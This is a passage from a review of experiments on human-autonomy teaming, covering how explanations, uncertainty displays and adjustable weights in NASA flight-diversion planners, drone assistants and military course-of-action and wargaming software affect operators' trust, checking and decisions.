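|---|---|---|---|
| Same information: match with planner | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Pilot knew more: match with planner | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Pilot knew more: match with pooled ranking | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Overall, pilots' agreement with the planner was 0.67 when both had the same information and 0.26 when the pilots knew more, a significant difference (p < 0.01). The pilots therefore used their extra information, even though they couldn't pass it on to the planner.

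The right-hand column is more worrying. When the planner's ranking ignored the missing fact, the pilots agreed more with that ranking and less with one another if it came with explanations. Neither change was statistically significant, and the pooled ranking came from the same pilots, so it isn't an independent standard. But Ho and colleagues suspect that the explanations may have been too convincing. This is plausible because explanations can cover only the factors in the planner's calculation, so they may all be true and still draw attention away from the sick passenger.

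Some of the pilots asked for a way to tell the planner the type of diversion, and the plays later provided one.

### More trust and less checking

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, repeated the comparison of explanations in a realistic ground station. Twelve airline pilots each worked through six scenarios in which they had to find airports for six aircraft at a time, under time pressure. The best option had at least an 80 per cent chance of a successful landing for half of the aircraft, and a 40 to 65 per cent chance for the rest.

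Pilots trusted the planner more when it explained more (p < 0.05), and they checked its recommendations less. They looked up the weather broadcast or the approach chart behind a recommendation more than 60 per cent of the time when the planner gave no probability, and 28 to 44 per cent of the time when it gave one. They also looked at other airports less often when the planner rated its choice as safe (about 38 per cent of the time, down from 74). When it rated its best option as risky, they kept looking for a better one about three-quarters of the time, however much it explained.

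That last pattern seems sensible. The pilots appear to have trusted the planner's estimate of the danger without being convinced that it had found the best diversion. Showing the reasons along with the probability made little further difference to how much they checked.

Sadler and colleagues conclude that transparency increased agreement with the planner, but their test of that effect was not significant (p > 0.10). The scenarios also make it hard to tell whether the extra trust was deserved. No airport was ever better than the planner's first choice by its own calculation, so pilots lost nothing by checking less. On a flight like the one to San Antonio, checking less might have caused them to miss the problem.

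While preparing for this study, two experts asked for a planner that could give some factors more weight than others. A related trial of the ground station, with five dispatchers and five pilots, had adjustable weights. But Battiste and colleagues report that one participant was "not always sure what the tool was prioritizing" and fell back on personal judgement. Adjustable weights are of little use to operators who can't tell what effect the weights have.

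NASA also switched the display from numerical estimates to descriptions in words. Brandt, Russell and colleagues report, in slides that share the title *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, that pilots found the numbers misleading. In Ho and colleagues' study, a 34 per cent chance of success meant a 66 per cent chance of not landing at the first attempt, which usually means going around and trying again. A pilot could easily mistake the 66 per cent for the chance of a crash.

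### Six operators at the ground station

Brandt and colleagues then compared the ground station with and without what they called its teaming features. Four dispatchers and two airline pilots took part. After about three and a half hours of training, each worked through two 50-minute scenarios, one with the features and one without. The order varied between participants. Each scenario required about six diversions, for reasons such as a sick passenger, an open cargo door or bad weather at the destination.

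In both versions the operator could call plays, see the ranked airports and look into others. The fuller version added the table of factors, the sliders and the electronic checklist, while the basic version used paper checklists.

The participants' ratings come from Brandt and colleagues. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, by Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, separately reports what the same six people did.

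| Measure | With features | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the diversions they chose (1–9) | 7.83 | 6.33 | .01 |
| Confidence in the planner's recommendations (1–9) | 6.67 | 5.33 | .17 |
| Recommendations were acceptable (1–9) | 6.67 | 5.33 | .12 |
| Would rely on the planner without hesitation (1–9) | 5.67 | 5.17 | .41 |
| Time per change of flight plan | 101 s | 64 s | .026 |
| Time looking at the planner | 54 s | 28 s | .009 |
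| Time looking at other displays (not the planner or traffic map) | 10 s | 16 s | .06 |

The participants were more confident in their own choices with the fuller station, but most other comparisons after each scenario were not significant. All six preferred the fuller station. They rated the weights 8.33 out of 9 for usefulness in choosing a diversion, and one said the display "gave me the ability to see why". They were less ready to hand the decision over to the planner, which one participant said still "needs some TLC to be trusted".

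With only six people, a difference has to be large and consistent to reach significance, so the nonsignificant results don't show that the features had no effect. The increase in confidence is also hard to interpret because nobody scored the airports the operators chose. Operators should be more confident if they are choosing better airports, but if their choices were no better, the features made their confidence less well calibrated.

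### Who moved the sliders

Operators took about 37 seconds longer on each flight plan change when they had the teaming features, although they reported a lower workload. Strybel and colleagues ask whether the extra time led to better solutions but do not answer the question. An extra half minute hardly matters in a weather diversion, but it might if there is a fire on board.

Operators probably spent some of that time reading. Even when they didn't move the sliders, they looked at the planner for 42 seconds, compared with 28 seconds in the basic version (p = .08).

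Their use of the sliders depended heavily on the event. Five of the six adjusted the distance weight for a lavatory fire. Two changed weights for bad weather at the destination, one for a wheel well fire, and one for the medical emergency, which is the example Brandt and colleagues use to explain the sliders.

The lavatory fire suggests that the preset weights for that play were wrong. If nearly every operator makes the same correction, a designer can build it into the play, and the next operator will get the better ranking without touching a slider, which would save time in an emergency. Sliders are more valuable when the right correction differs from one flight to the next, and a study would need many more diversions to show how often that happens.

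### Three features switched on together

Brandt and colleagues built the station around three principles: transparency, supported by the table of factors; two-way communication, supported by the sliders; and an interface that the operator directs, supported by the plays and checklist. The table, sliders and electronic checklist were always present or absent together, so any of them could have raised the operators' confidence. Participants liked the checklist even more than the weights, rating it 8.67 out of 9. Locking the sliders for half of the operators, with everything else the same, would have isolated the sliders' effect.

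The comparison is also weaker because operators at the basic station could still look into airports of their own choosing, which let them propose a rival option and have the planner evaluate it. The two reports differ on whether these operators also saw the planner's reasons. Brandt and colleagues say the map displayed the reasons in both versions, while Strybel and colleagues list them only for the version with the teaming features.

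Brandt, Russell and colleagues acknowledged that participants didn't always understand what a play was meant to achieve, and that the station had limited ability to suggest alternatives.

NASA next put the tools on a tablet in the cockpit. Twelve airline pilots each flew three 15-minute problems with the teaming features and three without. Battiste and colleagues report that the pilots again preferred having the features, but that their ratings of workload, trust and awareness of the situation did not differ between the two conditions. Five of the twelve pilots never moved a slider, and two others used the sliders in only one flight.

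### An assistant for firefighting drones

NASA later applied the same ideas to small drones that map wildfires. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten licensed drone pilots supervise four simulated drones. The drones tracked the progress of the fire and of the firebreaks bulldozers were cutting.

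The pilots again had a library of plays. They could send drones back to base, land them at once or give one drone's remaining route to another. In half of the trials they also had an assistant, which worked in four steps:

1. It displayed a mission risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a chat message whenever the score changed.
2. At a score of 50 it recommended a play and preselected the drones concerned.
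3. The pilot could type "why" to get the reasons for a change in risk or for a recommendation.
4. The pilot could carry out the play, modify it or choose another.

Each pilot flew four trials of about 15 minutes. In two, a single drone's battery drained too fast, and in the other two, worsening visibility affected all four drones. Each pilot had the assistant for one trial of each kind.

Ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust after each trial hardly differed. The pilots' actions differed a great deal.

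| Emergency | Pilots who acted, with assistant | Pilots who acted, without |
|---|---|---|
| Failing battery | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Poor visibility | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Dulchinos and colleagues call the study exploratory and give no significance test for these counts. A sign test, which looks only at the pilots who acted in one condition but not the other, gives a p-value of about 0.008 for the battery and 0.06 for the visibility. Pilots who acted in poor visibility took an average of 34 seconds with the assistant and 67 seconds without it. These averages leave out the five unassisted pilots who never acted, so they understate the assistant's advantage.

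Most of this benefit seems to have come from alerting the pilots to the problem. Without the assistant, most of the pilots didn't notice that a battery was running down, and a warning light might have helped them nearly as much. We can't tell from the study how much of the benefit came from the warning, the recommended play, or the chance to ask why. Several pilots said they would rather see the reasons without having to ask.

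Dulchinos and colleagues describe the assistant as a way to strengthen two-way communication, because it lets the software alert the operator to a developing risk. The diversion planner's sliders let the operator give information to the software, but the assistant had no equivalent for its risk score. NASA had scripted the scores and messages in advance, so a pilot who thought the visibility was improving could ignore the recommendation but not correct it. Nine of the ten pilots followed the recommended play in both of their assisted trials. The recommendations suited the emergencies, so the study can't show whether the pilots would have followed a bad one as readily.

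## Choosing among machine-made plans for several uncrewed vehicles

An operator controlling several uncrewed vehicles often has to decide which one to send. The fastest may burn the most fuel, and the one with the best sensors may be the easiest for an enemy to spot. Software, which researchers in this field usually call an agent, can prepare a course of action for every vehicle within seconds, but the operator still has to choose one while monitoring the other vehicles. NASA's firefighting assistant recommended one play at a time, but an agent can also show alternative plans side by side.

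### One, four or eight plans

A US Air Force experiment compared displays of one, four and eight courses of action. Twelve employees at an air base each completed 14 trials. Each trial was a series of about 15 tasks, and for each task the operator had 30 seconds to choose one of eight vehicles. The vehicles differed in four ways:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Quality | 10 to 60 points |
| Time | 15 to 45 simulated minutes |
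| Fuel | 5 to 22 gallons |
| Chance of detection | 5 to 60 per cent |

If the enemy detected the vehicle, the operator earned no points for that task. A trial lasted 480 simulated minutes, so faster vehicles left time for more tasks. Refuelling and missing the 30-second limit each used up 25 minutes.

The designers' example shows why the choice is hard. One vehicle earns 25 points in 16 minutes with a 50 per cent chance of detection, and another earns 10 points in 5 minutes with a 17 per cent chance. The first averages 12.5 points per task and the second 8.3, but the second averages more per minute, at 1.7 points compared with 0.8. The first is therefore better if the number of tasks is fixed, and the second is better if time is the tighter limit, provided the fuel lasts.

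The display was a chart with an axis for each factor and a coloured line for each vehicle, and a line of text below it named the agent's first choice. In every condition the operators could point at an axis or a vehicle to look up the figures for all eight, so the experiment varied what they saw at a glance without changing what they could look up.

There were also two agents, one that ranked the vehicles on all four factors and one that, as the operators knew, ignored detection. With the agent that ignored detection, operators scored lower when they saw only its top plan than when they saw its top four (p = 0.05). They decided fastest with four plans, about three seconds slower with eight, and slowest with one, because with one they had to look up the alternatives by hand. They also rated their workload highest with one plan. With the agent that used all four factors, eight plans led to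 more detections than one or four did, possibly because the chart was cluttered.

Seven of the twelve preferred four plans and four preferred eight. The other preferred four with the complete agent and eight with the incomplete one, and the group followed the same pattern when everyone could switch displays freely in the last two trials. This makes sense because an agent that ignores detection may rank the stealthiest vehicle too low to make the shortlist.

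Operators picked the agent's first choice in only 35 per cent of tasks. Several thought it gave too much weight to fuel, and many wanted to know what the weights were. Unlike operators of NASA's diversion planner, they couldn't see or change the weights.

A list of the four highest-ranked plans may contain four versions of the same plan. Roth and Schulte (2022) point out in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* that an operator who rejects a plan probably dislikes something about it that a similar plan is likely to share. They designed a mode for their agent that offers the best plan for each available drone, but did not have time to test it.

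### What to show about each plan

After settling how many plans to show, a designer has to decide what to show about each. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model to answer this question. Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The model applies these three steps to the agent itself.

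| Level | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing or proposing | Search this sector with a boat |
| 2 | Why | The boat's speed, its sensor coverage and the constraints on the plan |
| 3 | What the agent predicts, and how uncertain the prediction is | Fog may slow the boat, but it is unclear by how much |

The levels can be provided separately. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science organisation, Bhaskara (2017) noted that nobody had tested this.

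### Rejecting the wrong plan

The best-known test of the model is by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. College students played an operator defending a military base with uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. For each mission the agent offered plan A, its recommendation, and plan B, its second choice. Plan A was wrong in three out of eight missions because the agent's data lacked relevant information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent. The students received this information in messages, mixed with irrelevant ones.

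Each student completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. Bhaskara reports accuracy for the two higher levels and the gains from one level to the next, and the figures for the lowest level are calculated from these. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the five missions where plan A was right and the three where it was wrong.

| What the display showed | Accepted plan A when it was right | Rejected plan A when it was wrong | Correct overall |
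|---|---|---|---|
| The plans | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

An agent acting alone would have been right in five missions out of eight, or 62.5 per cent. The students beat that by about six percentage points when shown only the plans, even though they had the missing information, and by more than 23 points when shown everything. Mercado and colleagues found no accompanying increase in workload or response time.

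The agent's reasons helped the students accept good plans and reject bad ones. Its statements of uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting bad ones, plausibly because they showed where the agent's data had gaps. For example, a student who reads that the effect of fog is uncertain knows that a message about fog is worth rechecking.

In NASA's slide-based study of diversions, explanations seemed, if anything, to make pilots more likely to follow a flawed ranking. One possible reason for the difference is that the top level in Mercado's study also showed what the agent was unsure of. The agent's high error rate may have mattered too. It was wrong three times in eight, which gave the students good reason to check its plans. They might check far less if it were wrong once in a hundred missions.

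### When more explanation stops helping

Later experiments separated uncertainty from the other information at level 3. In a follow-up to Mercado's study, Stowers and colleagues started with plans and reasons, then added predictions, then uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reports that operators again did best when shown all of this information, but this time they took longer to respond. According to *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), operators improved most clearly at rejecting wrong plans.

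Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) warn in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* that showing uncertainty may make an agent seem less usable and less trustworthy. Those ratings should count for less than the quality of operators' decisions. Most commanders would want a display that helped operators catch more of an agent's mistakes, even if it made them like the agent a little less. The evidence that showing uncertainty helps operators catch mistakes is weaker than it looks, though, because Bhaskara found that the early report of this experiment left out the statistics needed to tell whether the accuracy gains were significant.

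In a less encouraging experiment, participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. They accepted fewer bad suggestions when RoboLeader gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, but the benefit disappeared when it also gave the age of the report, for example one hour. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants found the extra detail ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog is less reliable than a fresh one, but participants could not ask whether the fog was still there.

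In a second convoy experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. The explanations helped little overall and seemed to hurt the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. In another study, of a robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers, predictions helped people understand the robot's behaviour, but adding information about uncertainty did not help further.

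The benefits of transparency may also depend on how much of the job the software does. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments on running an industrial plant. Transparency helped operators when the automation controlled individual components, but the third experiment, in which the automation carried out whole procedures, did not show the same benefit. An agent that plans a mission for several vehicles is arguably more like the automation in the third experiment.

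Wording and layout also matter. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026) examined a shopping adviser that ranked products and explained the order. This explanation was its worst usability problem, because it listed each product's penalties, whereas people expected to see how well the product matched their needs. A chart of the matches caused less trouble. Shopping is very different from base defence, but an agent that ranks vehicles could easily produce the same kind of penalty table.

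### Treasure Hunter and its probabilities

In *Enhancing autonomy transparency*, Luo, Du and Yang (2020) displayed every available option, not just a shortlist, with the reasons for its rank. They built a game called Treasure Hunter, in which the player searches a four-by-four map for a gold bar worth 500 points. The player loses 10 points for each new square, 100 for falling into a pit, and 1,000 for meeting a monster called the wumpus, which also ends the game. A breeze indicates a pit in an adjacent square, and a stench indicates that the wumpus is nearby.

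An assistant works out from these clues which squares could be dangerous and recommends the next move. It scores each square as follows:

expected score = 500 × P(gold) − 100 × P(pit) − 1,000 × P(wumpus)

In one version of the game, players saw only a red star marking the recommended square. In the other, they also saw a table listing every possible next square from best to worst, with its probabilities and expected score. Thirty-four people played five maps with each version. The researchers discarded the data of six of them, four because the software malfunctioned and two because their scores were outliers.

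With the table, players' trust in the assistant rose from map to map and ended at about 8 out of 9, compared with about 6.8 without it. They also accepted more of its recommendations (p = 0.01). The 2020 paper reports that the table increased trust, which increased acceptance, which in turn increased the score. *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency on trust*, a later paper by Luo, Du and Yang on the same experiment, compared the scores directly and reported no significant effect of the table. (The statistics printed for this result are identical to those for acceptance, apparently by mistake, so readers can't check it.) Each effect in the 2020 paper could be real even if the table's overall effect on the score is very small. The direct comparison is the better guide to whether the table helps people find gold.

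There was also little room for improvement. Players accepted nearly all the recommendations with or without the table, and the assistant playing alone scored about 91 per cent of the maximum. Luo and colleagues reasonably argue that, because the assistant was this good, players who trusted it more had better calibrated trust. But the game can't show whether the table helps people spot bad advice, because following the advice was almost always right.

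The table's probabilities were poorly calibrated. The assistant gave equal chances to every outcome its logic had not ruled out, so any square known to be free of danger got a 50 per cent chance of holding the gold. If three safe squares were available, their chances added up to 150 per cent, even though each map had only one gold bar. On a first move without a breeze or stench, both neighbouring squares would show 50 per cent, although the researchers had chosen maps where the gold was never next to the start.

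The ranking still worked because it put safe squares ahead of risky ones. But players grew to trust an assistant more as it showed them probabilities that could not all be true. A table of options and reasons can make a system look well founded without letting its user check the numbers.

### Faster replies in a helicopter simulator

Roth and Schulte tested professionals on a task closer to real planning. Ten German military helicopter pilots, who averaged nearly 2,500 flight hours, flew simulated transport missions with three drones scouting for them. During each mission, troops on the ground asked to borrow a drone. The pilot had to fit the request into the mission plan without leaving the helicopter short of reconnaissance.

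Each pilot flew two missions in each of three conditions. In the manual condition, the pilot worked out the new plan alone. In the second, the agent offered a range of workable plans without ranking them. In the third, it proposed the plan it rated best. At an unannounced moment in every mission, the simulator froze and the pilots marked on an empty map where they thought each drone was. They then drew an area around each mark to show how uncertain they were.

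| Measure | Manual | Unranked alternatives | One proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deal with a request | 25 s | 18 s | 17 s |
| Workload (0–6) | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Error in drone positions (manual = 100) | 100 | 97 | 125 |
| Size of uncertainty area (manual = 100) | 100 | 79 | 130 |

With a single proposal, pilots responded about a third faster than they did by hand and reported the lowest workload, but they had a poorer idea of where their drones were. They seem to have realised this, since they drew larger areas of uncertainty. Roth and Schulte suggest that people remember a plan better if they worked through the decision themselves. Pilots who received unranked alternatives stayed aware of where their drones were and kept most of the speed gain, but switching between plans added some workload.

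Roth and Schulte present these results as trends that did not reach significance, and ten pilots are too few for a firm conclusion. Part of the time saved may have come from better-placed buttons, because the manual condition used controls spread across the screen and the other two used a single dialogue box. Performance was also measured only by speed, not by the quality of the plans, so a pilot who accepted a mediocre proposal in 17 seconds counted as doing better than one who found an excellent plan in 25.

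If pilots do lose awareness, the agent's mistakes would also be harder to catch, because a pilot who has lost track of a drone is less likely to notice that a plan sends it the wrong way.

### Answering the agent back

Unlike Mercado's students and the Treasure Hunter players, the pilots in the single-proposal condition could constrain the plan if they disliked the proposal. They could name the drone that should take the request, and the agent would find the best plan using that drone. They could also fix the point in the mission at which the drone would do the extra task. The agent revised the plan to meet each constraint. This exchange went both ways, but it was narrow because the pilots couldn't report facts or ask for reasons. Roth and Schulte did not test the proposal without these controls, so their experiment can't show what the controls contributed.

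IMPACT, the full base-defence system behind Mercado's simplified task, gives the operator more options. Chen and colleagues describe interfaces that let an operator revise the constraints the agent uses and ask for more of its reasoning. They also explain how transparency could help an operator make such a revision. Suppose the agent shows that its plan rests on three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that the third no longer applies. The operator can tell the agent to drop it and plan again. Without the explanation, the operator might not have known that the agent was using the third constraint.

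Chen and colleagues extended their model in 2018 so that information about goals, reasons and predictions flows both ways between the operator and the agent. They acknowledged that the effect on performance of the information the operator gives the agent "remains to be seen". They also proposed adding a chat box to the student version, which would require either extensive operator training or an agent that could understand ordinary language. Getting an agent to understand ordinary language was a serious obstacle in 2018 but is much less of one now.

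Barnes and colleagues describe an early trial of two-way graphics. Nine people with combat experience in the Israeli army directed a drone by marking up its images, and the images updated as the mission went on. The participants found this a workable way to share information. However, a person played the agent, so the trial is better evidence of how useful annotated pictures are than of what software could do with the annotations.

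The students in Mercado's experiment could not reply to the agent, and the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit even if they had, because plan B was right whenever plan A was wrong. A student who spotted the problem only had to reject A, and an agent that replanned using the message would also have chosen B. Students who missed the significance of a message would not have passed it on to the agent. Replying is more useful when many plans remain after the first is rejected, and when the new fact changes their order in ways the operator can't easily work out.

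The Air Force experiment, which had eight options, gives a rough idea of how much one correction might have helped. Telling the incomplete agent to take detection into account would have made it very similar to the complete one. The researchers expected more detections with the incomplete agent but did not find them. They suspect that the operators, who had been warned that the agent ignored detection, watched the detection figures more closely themselves. An operator can make that correction by eye when a chart shows four numbers per vehicle. Doing so would be much harder with a route for three drones, where moving one task delays all those after it.

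## Testing military plans by simulated play

A plan for an army brigade can contain hundreds of linked tasks, and the enemy will try to disrupt them. Officers wargame such a plan against the enemy's likely responses because they can't judge it from a chart with a few numbers. Software can now do part of the wargaming, and some systems also search for better plans.

### Comparing plans by hand

The US Army's planning process has seven steps. As *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022) describes it, a staff develops courses of action in step 3, wargames them in step 4 and compares them in step 5. The commander approves one in step 6.

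Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) describe the wargaming more fully in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*. The commander typically provides at least three plans, each as a sketch and a short statement. Three or four officers then spend two to eight hours working out the details. For each important action, they ask how the enemy could react and what counteraction would limit the damage. They also estimate losses, supplies and timing. They record everything in a table called a synchronization matrix, with time periods across the top and functions such as intelligence and logistics down the side.

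A staff can compare the plans by ranking them on each criterion, weighting the ranks and adding them up. This is quick, but it ignores how much better one plan is than another. A plan gets the same credit for losing one vehicle fewer than its rival as for losing a hundred fewer.

Someone also has to play the enemy. In the US Marine Corps, according to the Marine Corps Association's *What if…?* (2002), the intelligence section or a "red cell" plays this role and acts independently. But staffs often have too little time to do it properly. Appleget, Kline and Burks write that the staffs of senior US commanders hold at best one wargame per plan, which tests the commander's preferred course of action against the enemy's most likely one.

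Skill is a problem too. An instructor with 17 years at the Army's staff college reports in Small Wars Journal that students and teachers struggle with four of the eight steps of a wargame. According to a U.S. Army article, Army schools share no standard wargame, so staffs improvise the rules. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *How to Master Wargaming* (2020) describes a battalion that took its objective but suffered heavy losses, which its commander blamed on poor wargaming. The commander wanted a "thinking enemy" and less time spent filling in matrices.

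### CADET and the enemy's reaction

Kott and colleagues built a program called CADET for the US Army around 2000. The operator enters between two and twenty high-level tasks, including estimates of what the enemy will do. In about 20 seconds, CADET breaks these down into as many as 500 detailed actions, assigns units and times to them, and estimates losses and supplies.

The program follows the same cycle as a human staff. Its rules attach a likely enemy reaction to certain friendly actions, and a friendly counteraction to that reaction. It stops after these three moves because Kott and colleagues found that a fourth added detail without making the plan more useful. By that point, it is too uncertain whether the earlier moves will happen.

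CADET doesn't compare alternative reactions and choose the strongest. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore give the enemy a move that an intelligent opponent would avoid, which would make a large part of the plan wrong.

When CADET can't satisfy a constraint, it completes the plan anyway and highlights the problem. Kott and colleagues chose this design because operators often knew a workaround that wasn't in the program's rules, or were willing to accept the risk. The operators could then edit the detailed plan, or change the outline and run CADET again.

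Operators could also pause CADET after every ten or so new tasks to make corrections. They typically did this only a few times. Once they were familiar with the program and trusted its conclusions, they let it produce the whole plan, so an interface that allows frequent exchanges won't necessarily lead to them. Letting CADET run uninterrupted may have been a sensible way to save time or an early sign of over-reliance, but Kott and colleagues did not test which.

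Kott and colleagues asked nine senior officers, most of them still serving, to judge the quality of the plans. The test used five brigade operations from past exercises, for which human staffs had already written plans. CADET produced its own plans for the same operations, and a retired officer edited 2 or 3 per cent of the entries. The researchers then made a second copy of each plan in a different style, so that some human plans looked machine-made and some of CADET's looked human. They did not tell the judges how each plan had been produced.

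| | Human staff | CADET with light editing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean grade (5 = typical of current practice) | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Time per plan | about 16 person-hours | about 0.4 person-hours |

The difference in grades was not significant, but the test was too small to show that the plans were equally good. Nine judges each graded four plans, which gives about 18 sets of grades per side. With a standard deviation of about 2, the true difference could be more than a point in either direction. The judges also graded the plans on paper, and nobody played them out against an opponent.

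CADET's time saving is much clearer, even though the 16 hours is an estimate from people who had attended similar exercises and the 0.4 hours leaves out the time needed to enter the outline. The experiment did not test whether exchanges with an operator improved the plans, since the only human contribution after the outline was one officer's light editing.

In a second experiment, a team of eight officers planned with CADET and other aids while another eight planned by hand. The team using the aids finished much faster, with plans of comparable quality. Because there was only one team in each condition, differences between the officers could account for part of the result.

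Operators also had trouble reading CADET's synchronization matrices, although the format was familiar. Kott and colleagues suspect that such a matrix works as shorthand for one's own reasoning but is much less useful for following someone else's. This is a problem for any system that expects its operator to challenge a plan, because the operator may see the whole plan and still find it hard to understand.

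### Searching with a combat simulation

CADET worked out the details of a plan but left its main idea alone. A later US Army prototype tries to improve the plan itself. In *AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process* (2020), Schwartz, O'Neill and colleagues argue that wargaming by hand leaves many assumptions untested and allows a staff to consider very few alternatives. Their tool works as a loop:

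1. The staff enters its own plan and an enemy plan.
2. The software changes something in the staff's plan.
3. It runs the changed plan through a combat simulation.
4. It uses the result to look for further improvements, and repeats steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. It shows the staff the improved plans.

Each simulation takes time, and an army in the field has limited computing power, so the software considers only changes that make sense under military doctrine. The paper's keywords include genetic algorithms, which keep a pool of good solutions and produce new ones by altering and combining them.

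C4ISRNET's *Army AI helper would suggest actions in multidomain fights* describes how operators use the tool, by then called the Artificial Intelligence Course of Action Recommender. The operator sets the objectives and priorities, and a graph compares the software's options with the operator's original plan. The operator can select any option and watch it play out like a video, pausing it or speeding it up. Schwartz says that operators can then decide whether they trust the simulation in that instance.

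The operator has a lot of influence before the search starts and can choose freely when it ends. The team was still working on letting commanders focus on particular parts of a mission. The playback helps the officer spot mistakes, such as a column crossing a bridge that can't carry its vehicles, but the officer still has to enter the bridge's limit into the software.

Limiting the search to changes that follow doctrine saves time but may exclude an unusual plan that would have surprised the enemy. The simulation covered only land combat, and the developers found cyberattacks especially hard to model. They considered imitating the effects by reducing a unit's combat power or the range of its equipment. The most important limit is probably that the software, as Schwartz and colleagues describe it, improves the friendly side's plan but not the enemy's.

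C4ISRNET reported that the tool had found improvements in commanders' plans. If those improvements were measured in the same simulation that guided the search, they show that the search works, but not that the new plans would do better in battle.

### What six wargaming experts wanted

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation working on the recommender, asked experienced wargamers what they would want from it. In *Human Machine Teaming Elements of AI-enabled Course of Action Wargaming*, Dominguez, McDermott and Brown (2020) interviewed six instructors from Army leadership schools, two at a time, in two-hour sessions. They asked which part of wargaming was hardest, what the best imaginable system would do, and when a wargame had gone well or badly. They then grouped the answers into themes and summarised these as short statements of user needs.

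The published examples are mostly about the enemy. One expert said, "It is a challenge to visualize multiple enemy COAs [courses of action]." The researchers turned this into a request to see the different ways the enemy could react, so a planner could work out counteractions. In another example, a planner wants to know how likely each enemy plan is to decide how much time to spend preparing for it.

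A search that improves only the friendly plan doesn't serve these requests well. A planner who wants to see five possible enemy reactions may get little from seeing the five best friendly plans against one of them. Six instructors are too few to represent a whole army, and the researchers wrote the final statements themselves. But the complaint matches what Appleget and colleagues say about staffs that play against a single enemy plan.

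Dominguez and colleagues planned to measure later whether operators' trust matched the system's reliability. One proposed measure was how often operators correctly accepted its advice.

### SWAP and 52 Norwegian cadets

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment presented a prototype planning simulation, SWAP, to a much larger group. Operators draw a plan on a digital map, and SWAP simulates it to show the likely fighting, losses, timing and use of supplies. SWAP also suggests routes and good observation points but doesn't generate whole courses of action.

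*Simulation-Based Decision Support for Military Planning* (Seehuus, Rise and colleagues, 2019) reports a February 2019 trial of SWAP with 52 final-year cadets from the Norwegian Military Academy. The cadets worked in 17 groups of about three. Each group planned one battalion operation with SWAP and another with traditional methods, and about half the groups used SWAP first. This cross-over design compares each group with itself, so differences in ability between groups matter less.

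The cadets heard about the tactical problem and saw SWAP demonstrated two days beforehand. On the day, they had 30 minutes to practise with the software, then two hours to develop several courses of action and prepare a briefing that recommended one. The enemy followed a plan the researchers had written in advance. After each session, the cadets filled in individual questionnaires about their experience of planning.

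Seehuus and colleagues designed the study to test several hypotheses about analytical and intuitive decision-making, but they left those results for a later publication. The 2019 paper reports mainly what the cadets said about the software, so it can't show whether SWAP led to better plans or faster planning. The researchers also told the cadets that trying out SWAP mattered more than producing a good briefing, which would bias a comparison of the briefings against SWAP.

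The biggest practical problem was the simulation's speed. It ran at about seven times real time, so a seven-hour battle would take an hour to simulate, and the cadets had only two hours for the whole task. They couldn't simulate several plans and still finish the briefing. The study therefore mainly tested a digital map with terrain tools and an occasional simulation, rather than the use of simulation to compare plans.

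One group's briefing nevertheless shows how operators could use a simulation to revise their plan. The simulation predicted that the engineers would suffer the highest losses under the group's plan. The group listed this as a weakness and recommended changing when the engineers moved forward.

The cadets were generally positive, and many of their suggestions were about having more control over this exchange:

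- They wanted to be able to change the plan while the simulation was running.
- They wanted to decide how much the route planner valued time, cover and the threat from the enemy, and some wanted to draw a route entirely by themselves.
- They wanted to stop the simulation at any time and get a summary of the results so far.
- They wanted more ways to coordinate units, such as setting the conditions under which a task should start.

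Seehuus and colleagues also concluded that simulating a plan in stages makes more sense than simulating it all at once. A staff would plan the first tasks, simulate them, and use the resulting positions and losses to decide what to do next. SWAP didn't allow this because it returned every unit to its starting state whenever the operator went back to planning.

The study led to two broader requirements. Simulations have to be fast and automated if staffs are to compare plans under time pressure, and the software has to make the limits of its models explicit so that operators can allow for them. SWAP's route planner, for example, estimated the travel time for a single tank, so the operator had to add time for a whole unit. Its tool for finding observation points ignored vegetation.

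The academy's usual method is slower. Students spend 10 to 12 hours simulating the one plan they have chosen, while other groups operate units and play the opposing side. Automating the simulation saves most of that labour, but with a scripted enemy there are no human opponents to look for weaknesses in the plan.

### Thousands of plans from a Swedish search

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system, built at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, that recommends where a battalion should place its platoons. It evaluates thousands of plans in minutes. With 16 distinct platoons and 14 possible areas, there are 14¹⁶ arrangements, or about two billion billion, which is too many to try. The software starts with 256 varied arrangements, simulates each one, and creates new ones by moving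 single platoons or combining two good arrangements. Each new arrangement joins the pool and the worst one drops out.

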